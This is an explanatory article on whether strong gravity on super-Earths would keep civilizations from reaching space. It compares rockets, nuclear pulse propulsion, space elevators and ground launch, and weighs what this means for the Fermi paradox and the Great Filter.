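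NASA plans to launch SR-1 Freedom, a nuclear electric craft whose reactor will power ion-type thrusters, toward Mars in late 2028. It completed a major review of the mission in November (NASA, 2026). The reactor will not start until 48 hours into the flight, after the craft has escaped Earth's gravity, according to World Nuclear News' *NASA, DOE join forces for 'new era' of space technologies* (2026). So neither project was meant to replace the launch rocket.

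They could leave using nuclear pulse propulsion, in which a spacecraft drops small nuclear bombs behind itself and the blasts push against a heavy plate with shock absorbers. American engineers studied the idea as Project Orion from 1958 to 1965, and a small model flew briefly on chemical explosives. Their designs had specific impulses of roughly 2,000 seconds or more, which would reduce the mass ratio for the example planet to about 4. The thrust would also be strong enough to launch from the ground.

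Hippke said in *No Way Out?* that nuclear pulse propulsion might be the only way off a planet of more than ten Earth masses. He noted that about one launch in a hundred fails, and that such a failure could do dramatic damage to the environment. He could imagine a society accepting this risk for a single flagship mission, such as a visit to a moon. Even a successful launch would set off a series of nuclear explosions in the planet's atmosphere. Pulse propulsion might therefore get a civilization off the planet once, but it seems unlikely to support regular traffic.

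### Space elevators

A space elevator is a cable that runs from the equator to beyond stationary orbit, the height at which a satellite circles once per planetary day and so stays above the same spot. Gravity pulls the part of the cable below that height down, while the planet's rotation pulls the part above it outward. If the two balance, the cable stays up, and vehicles can climb it without rocket fuel.

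The cable has to support its own weight, so it must be thickest at stationary orbit, where the tension is greatest. Pearson (1975), in *The orbital tower*, worked out how much thicker. If the stress is the same along the whole cable, the cross-section at stationary orbit divided by the cross-section at the ground is

taper ratio = exp[(density / strength) × gR × (1 + x/2 − 1.5 x^(1/3))]

Here g is surface gravity, R is the planet's radius, and x = ω²R/g, where ω is the planet's rotation rate in radians per second. gR equals half the square of the escape velocity. The exponent in a rocket's mass ratio grows only in proportion to escape velocity, so a heavy planet is a bigger obstacle to an elevator than to a rocket.

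With Howe's cable material and a 24-hour day, the taper ratio is about 27 for Earth and about 900 million for the example planet. On the example planet, a cable with a cross-section of one square millimeter at the ground would be about 33 meters across at stationary orbit. Faster rotation lowers that orbit and reduces the taper ratio, but a ten-hour day still leaves it at nearly 30 million.

Better materials would help greatly, because the taper ratio depends exponentially on strength too. *Building the Space Elevator* (2018) gives a ratio of only 2.6 for Earth, with a safety factor of two, if nanotubes reach their theoretical strength of 130 GPa. The same material would give a ratio of about 400 on the example planet, which is enormous but no longer absurd. However, the strongest composites the paper cites reach only 25 to 31 GPa, and raw nanotubes were no more than a few centimeters long.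 In an April preprint, Hippke describes nanotubes as barely sufficient for Earth and concludes that if nothing stronger is possible, elevators on super-Earths will not work and nuclear rockets are the only option.

An elevator also cannot be the first step into space, because building one from a super-Earth would already require a large space program. Pearson proposed building it outward from stationary orbit, which is about 80,000 km above the example planet and 35,800 km above Earth. For an elevator on Earth with a taper ratio of ten, he estimated that construction would take about 24,000 flights of an advanced space shuttle, or fewer if the first thin strand helped to lift the rest.

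### Launching from the ground

The rocket equation applies only to craft that carry their own propellant. A magnetic track or a very large gun leaves the energy source on the ground. The energy required is modest, about 100 kilowatt-hours before losses to accelerate one kilogram to 27.1 km/s.

One difficulty is that a track long enough to reach 27.1 km/s would have to run about 3,700 km for passengers who could stand 10 g, though only 37 km for cargo built for 1,000 g. The other is that a projectile is at its fastest in the lower atmosphere, where a rocket is still slow. At 27.1 km/s in air as dense as Earth's at sea level, the pressure on the projectile's nose would be more than 4,000 atmospheres, and it would heat up about 14 times as fast as one leaving Earth at 11.2 km/s. Launching from a high mountain would therefore help a projectile much more than it helps a rocket. Som mentions magnetic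 tracks but leaves them out of the model.

A shorter track could replace part of a rocket's first stage. For a rocket with a specific impulse of 400 seconds, a track that supplied 2 km/s would cut the launch mass by about 40 percent without exposing the craft to such extreme heat.

Laser propulsion is another way to avoid the problem. A laser on the ground heats propellant on the craft, or the air beneath it, so the craft can climb slowly through the thick air and still have a fast exhaust. But at 3.46 g, with an exhaust velocity of 10 km/s, each ton of craft would need about 170 megawatts of power just to hover, and more to climb. On Earth, lasers have so far lifted only small models, to heights of tens of meters.

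## Could this explain why we see no sign of aliens?

Rockets get very expensive on heavy planets. To get from there to an empty sky, the argument needs four claims:

1. Most civilizations arise on heavy planets.
2. They never leave, or leave so late that it matters.
3. A civilization that stays at home is invisible from Earth.
4. The exceptions are so rare that none has expanded.

Hippke's own argument is narrower. He does not need anyone to be trapped forever, only delayed.

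### Delay and extinction

The journal version of *Spaceflight from Super-Earths is difficult* adds a section on SETI, in which Hippke argues that costly spaceflight delays a civilization's first colonies. A single catastrophe can end a civilization that has no colonies, so a longer delay means more civilizations die before they spread. This shortens L, the average time a civilization stays detectable. L is the last factor in the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilizations in the Galaxy.

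Hippke cites an extinction risk of 0.2 percent per year. If that risk is constant, the share of civilizations that survive a delay of t years is 0.998^t, or 82 percent after a century and 13.5 percent after 1,000 years. If civilizations with colonies last much longer than those without, a delay of 1,000 years would reduce L, and with it the number of detectable civilizations, by a factor of about seven.

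Nobody has watched a technological civilization die out, so the 0.2 percent annual risk is a judgment. The danger would have to come from technology, because humans have survived natural hazards for some 300,000 years, which would be practically impossible at that rate. The risk is also unlikely to be the same everywhere, and the share of civilizations that survive a long delay depends mostly on the safest ones. After 5,000 years at 0.2 percent, about one civilization in 22,000 is left. But if one in ten faces a risk of only 0.02 percent, nearly 4 percent of the total survive.

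*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) presents a similar model. If a million people can each release a civilization-ending organism, and each has a one-in-a-billion chance per year of doing so, half of all civilizations are gone after about 700 years, and only one in 10^24 is left after 56,000 years. A constant risk can therefore produce a filter of any size, given enough time. Gravity only lengthens the time that civilizations are exposed to that risk.

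Hippke's argument also assumes that colonies remove the risk. A colony that depends on supplies from home cannot outlast the civilization that sends them, and a war or an engineered disease could reach even a self-sufficient colony. Hanson counts an expansion as lasting only once it is too large for any single disaster to destroy, and a base on a nearby moon is far too small. Strong gravity might even reduce one danger, since it hinders long-range missiles as well as space rockets.

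### How many civilizations would live on heavy planets?

Recent counts do not show that heavy planets outnumber light ones where life could exist. *Exoplanet Orbital Distribution around FGK Sun-like Host Stars I* (Zeng, Werner and colleagues, 2026) estimates about 0.1 planets of one to two Earth radii per Sun-like star in the habitable zone, where a planet could have liquid water on its surface. *Modeling the Impact of Unresolved Stellar Companions on Detection Sensitivity* (Bergsten, Ciardi and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.08 to 0.12 planets of 0.7 to 1.5 Earth radii per star with a narrow definition of the zone, and 0.13 to 0.19 with a generous one. The size ranges overlap, and both estimates extrapolate from planets closer to their stars. Zeng and colleagues warn that planets smaller than Earth could be much more numerous, because the Kepler telescope was poor at finding them. The same bias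 affects the SETI Institute's count, in which super-Earths were 50 percent more common than Earth-sized planets.

Large planets seem to be scarce in the habitable zones of small red dwarfs. *TESS Planet Occurrence Rates Reveal the Disappearance of the Radius Valley* (2026) gives 0.14 planets per star in this zone for sizes of 0.8 to 1.5 Earth radii, and only 0.18 per star for all sizes from 0.4 to 6.5 Earth radii. Both figures are uncertain by about two-thirds.

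A large planet also has to be rocky for the argument to apply. Hippke puts the upper size of rocky planets at 2 ± 0.6 Earth radii. *"Mega-Earths" are likely an artifact of stellar activity* (Brinkman and Cowan, 2026) places the change from bare rock to planets with substantial envelopes at 1.5 to 1.75 Earth radii, or four to five Earth masses. Some rocky planets are heavier, but simulations of planet formation suggest a maximum of about ten Earth masses. The boundary is hard to determine because a rocky planet, an ocean world and a rocky core under a thin layer of gas can all have the same mass and radius (*A Homogeneous Benchmark of Exoplanet Mass-Radius Relations*, 2026).

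Astronomers have reported four apparently rocky planets above ten Earth masses. Brinkman and Cowan point out that all four orbit magnetically active stars, whose spots can distort the measurement of a planet's mass. Only about a third of the stars in their comparison sample are that active, so the chance that all four would be active by coincidence is about 1 percent. They conclude that the masses are wrong. If they are right, the heaviest rocky planets are roughly at the mass limit Hippke and Som give for chemical rockets, and hardly any rocky planet is too heavy for such rockets to leave.

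The limit may be even lower in the habitable zone of a Sun-like star. In *Carving the Edges of the Rocky Planet Population*, Lee and Owen (2025) study planets so close to their stars that radiation can boil off their gas and leave bare rock. Their formula shows that planets of up to about 18 Earth masses can lose their gas this way over five billion years on a one-day orbit. For a one-year orbit, which is well outside the range they studied, the formula gives a limit of only about 1.3 Earth masses. To end up as bare rock, a planet of five or ten Earth masses at Earth's distance would therefore have to form with little gas or lose it in some other way, such as a giant collision. Many rocky planets in such orbits may have only a few Earth masses, and a rocket of several hundred tons can send out a probe from a planet of that size.

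Water may rule out other super-Earths. Anders Sandberg told Gizmodo that super-Earths are likely to be covered by ocean, which would make it hard to get metal for rockets. It might also prevent life from starting, if early biomolecules needed alternating wet and dry conditions. *Most Super-Earths Have Less Than 3% Water* (2024) is compatible with his view, because Earth's oceans are only about 0.02 percent of its mass. Even the paper's limit for the heaviest super-Earths in one scenario, about 0.2 percent, would allow nine times Earth's share. If Sandberg is right about how life starts, many of these planets have no inhabitants for gravity to keep from leaving.

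The best defense of the claim is that heavy planets might suit life better, as Heller and Armstrong argue. If heavy and light planets were equally common but heavy ones were ten times as likely to produce a civilization, 91 percent of civilizations would live on heavy planets. Nothing rules this out, but Heller and Armstrong's argument covers only planets of up to two or three Earth masses, which are fairly easy to leave. The fact that we live on a light planet is also weak evidence against such a tenfold advantage, since a civilization picked at random would then have only a 9 percent chance of living on one. Whether humanity counts as a random pick is disputed.

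### Would they stay?

In a reply to Hippke for the SETI Institute, Seth Shostak considers a planet twice as wide as Earth and eight times as massive. He estimates that a rocket able to send 17 tons to deep space, as the Falcon Heavy can, would weigh 15,000 tons there instead of 1,500. His estimate is too low. The planet's escape velocity is twice Earth's, so at Hippke's specific impulse of 350 seconds the rocket would have to be 26 times as heavy as on Earth. It would weigh about 39,000 tons, or thirteen times as much as a Saturn V.

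Shostak makes a better point when he asks what it would matter if gravity delayed a space program by 50 or 100 years. Even at Hippke's risk of 0.2 percent per year, only 10 to 18 percent of civilizations would die out during such a delay. And if none died out while waiting, a delay of a million years would be trivial compared with the average head start of 2.5 billion years that Crawford estimates for other technological species.

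The demands of interstellar travel make a permanent trap even less likely. A craft cruising at 27.1 km/s, the escape velocity of Hippke's example planet, would take about 47,000 years to travel the distance between the Sun and its nearest star. Making the trip in 1,000 years would require 47 times that speed and 2,200 times as much energy per kilogram. A civilization that can do this has propulsion far beyond chemical rockets, and leaving its planet takes only a small part of the energy needed for the trip.

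Perhaps nobody develops such propulsion without first practicing in space. A species that can afford only one launch per generation may never build the industry that starships require. Slow ships that carry a whole community for thousands of years would also be very heavy, and gravity would make their parts expensive to launch. But some plans for reaching the stars don't need heavy cargo. Hanson expects self-reproducing probes weighing less than a kilogram to become possible within a few centuries. In Som's model, launch mass is proportional to payload, so a one-kilogram probe could leave the example planet on a rocket of about 19 tons. A real rocket that small would perform worse, but cost would no longer be the obstacle.

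### Would we miss a civilization that stayed at home?

Radio and laser signals leave a heavy planet as easily as a lighter one, and Hippke expects civilizations on super-Earths to make more use of both. The trap could therefore explain why no aliens have visited us, but not why we have detected no signals from them. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) uses the name Fermi paradox only for the absence of visitors and calls the lack of detected signals the Great Silence.

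A civilization confined to one planet would still be harder to notice than one that had spread. It would have only one planet's energy to use, and it could not surround its star with solar collectors or leave traces in other systems. It might also emit detectable radio signals only briefly. Quiroga Rodríguez (2024), in *Introducing the Exoplanet Escape Factor and the Fishbowl Worlds*, calculates that humans have used radio for 2.4 percent of the history of civilization, and notes that our radio emissions may decrease because the Internet runs largely through undersea cables. For these reasons, a search might miss any civilization that stays on its home planet, regardless of the planet's mass.

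### One exception is enough

Hanson's Great Filter concerns visible expansion, so a civilization that only broadcasts counts as stopped. We can then calculate gravity's share of the filter. *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity* (2015) writes the expected number of expanding civilizations as N × p × q, where N is the number of planets, p is the chance that a planet produces a civilization like ours, and q is the chance that such a civilization expands. Since we see none, the product should be about one at most.

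If gravity traps 90 percent of civilizations, q falls by a factor of ten. Hanson's filter has to reduce 10^21 stars to no visible civilizations, so 20 of the 21 factors of ten remain unexplained. Trapping 99.9 percent would account for three. For gravity to account for all 21, no more than about one civilization in 10^21 could live on a planet it can leave, assuming one civilization per star. Roughly one Sun-like star in ten has an Earth-sized planet in its habitable zone, so civilizations would have to be almost completely absent from such planets. If civilizations are rare to begin with, gravity would need to account for less of the filter, but something else would then account for most of it.

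The few civilizations that escape matter because their numbers grow as they expand. Hanson argues that a few individuals of one species are enough to start filling a new niche, even if everyone else is content to stay. A single expanding civilization could cross the Galaxy in a few million years or less. It would eventually reach the planets of trapped civilizations, which could do little to stop it.

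If each civilization in the Galaxy independently has a 90 percent chance of being trapped, the chance that all of them are trapped is 35 percent with ten civilizations and about one in 38,000 with 100. The gravity trap can therefore make a noticeable difference only if civilizations are already rare.

Sandberg doubted the explanation because Earth shows that not every civilization faces this barrier. He still allowed that some aliens might be "practically locked onto their worlds."

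### Fishbowl worlds

Quiroga Rodríguez classifies planets by their "exoplanet escape factor", which is a planet's escape velocity divided by Earth's. A civilization could reasonably leave a planet with a factor between 0.4 and 2.2. Below 0.4, the planet might not hold an atmosphere or liquid water. Above 2.2, it is a "fishbowl world", whose inhabitants could not leave with "any conceivable amount of fuel."

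The paper bases this range on Hippke's work, but Hippke considers it just about possible to leave his example planet, which has an escape factor of 2.4. A planet of Earth-like composition with a factor of 2.2 would have nearly nine Earth masses. By Som's equations, launching a one-ton probe from it would require a launch mass of roughly 7,000 tons, which is large but conceivable. The classification also doesn't account for composition. Its most extreme case, Kepler-131c, has a factor of 3.13. A rocky planet would need about 23 Earth masses to reach that, more than twice the apparent maximum for rocky planets, so either Kepler-131c is not rocky or its measurements are wrong.

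Quiroga Rodríguez also counts worlds under permanent cloud and oceans sealed beneath ice as fishbowls. For an underwater species, the harder problem may be developing electronics at all. Without them it would have no radio either, so an ocean comes closer than gravity to making a civilization invisible.

### Escaping the star

A civilization that gets off its planet still has to escape its star's gravity, which is harder around a red dwarf than around the Sun. *Interstellar Escape from Proxima b is Barely Possible with Chemical Rockets* (Loeb, 2018) attributes this to the dimness of red dwarfs. A planet has to orbit very close to one to stay warm, which puts it deep in the star's gravity. A star's brightness scales roughly with the cube of its mass, and the distance of the habitable zone scales with the square root of the brightness. The speed needed to escape from that zone therefore scales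 with stellar mass to the power of −1/4. Escaping from the orbit of Proxima b, a planet in the habitable zone of the nearest star, takes about 65 km/s relative to the star, compared with 42 km/s at Earth's distance from the Sun.

The planet's own motion supplies most of the speed needed to escape the star if the rocket leaves in the same direction. Loeb puts the remainder at about 30 km/s. Lingam and Loeb (2018), in *Limitations of Chemical Propulsion for Interstellar Escape from Habitable Zones*, use a formula in which the remainder is 29 percent of the escape speed, or 19 km/s for Proxima b. They treat a mass ratio of 1,000 as a reasonable cutoff and conclude that chemical rockets are impractical for leaving stars below about 0.2 solar masses. Proxima has 0.12 solar masses, but 19 km/s requires a mass ratio of 75 with their hydrogen engine, or about 150 if the rocket must also escape an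 Earth-like planet. Both ratios are well under 1,000, so their 0.2-solar-mass limit looks too strict.

A rocket leaving a super-Earth system has to escape both the planet's gravity and the star's. The speed it needs is less than the sum of the speeds for each, because a rocket gains more energy from fuel burned deep in the planet's gravity. If Hippke's example planet were in Proxima b's orbit, a rocket would have to reach 33 km/s to escape both, instead of 27 km/s to escape the planet alone. With a hydrogen engine, that makes the mass ratio about four times as large.

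Red dwarfs are the most common stars, so this barrier could affect more civilizations than heavy planets do. But those civilizations could still settle the other planets of their own system, which would already make them safer from a single disaster. Lingam and Loeb suggest that they might turn to light sails, thin sheets that light pushes without fuel. Light leaking from such a propulsion system could be visible from afar, so this barrier might make a civilization easier to detect.

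### Is Earth favored for space travel?

The astronomer Guillermo Gonzalez considered both barriers together in a 2020 article, "The Solar System: Favored for Space Travel". He compares Earth with a typical super-Earth, where stronger gravity and thicker air would make launch and re-entry harder. He also compares the Sun with less massive stars, and concludes that Earth and the Solar System are unusually well suited to space exploration. The article appeared in *BIO-Complexity*, a journal devoted to intelligent design, the view that some features of nature are the work of a designer. Gonzalez had earlier co-written *The Privileged Planet*, which argues that Earth's suitability for scientific discovery points to design.

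Critics in the forum discussion *A new Biocomplexity article* replied that large planets are overrepresented among known exoplanets because they are easier to find. They also noted that a Mars-sized planet would be easier to leave than Earth, and that Gonzalez himself finds it odd that Earth is so close to his upper limit for crewed flight. One commenter added that if planets come in random sizes, some will be like Earth without anyone planning it. Others thought his basic point was sound because the fair comparison is with habitable planets. The validity of the calculations does not depend on who published them, and their results agree with Hippke's and Loeb's on the direction of both effects. They show that Earth is a convenient place to launch from, but this is not evidence that anyone chose it.

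### What the filter would mean for humanity

We have already passed gravity's part of the Great Filter, but it accounts for only a factor of ten, so there could still be plenty of danger ahead. Hippke's version is less comforting because safety depends on having colonies, not rockets, and humans have no colony that could survive without Earth. If his 0.2 percent risk applies to us, we still face it every year.

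The trap would also change what finding aliens would imply. *Observational Constraints on the Great Filter* (2020) repeats Hanson's warning that such a discovery would be bad news. That warning would apply less to a radio signal from a planet of nine Earth masses than to one from a planet as light as Earth, because the heavier planet's gravity might explain why the senders had not spread.
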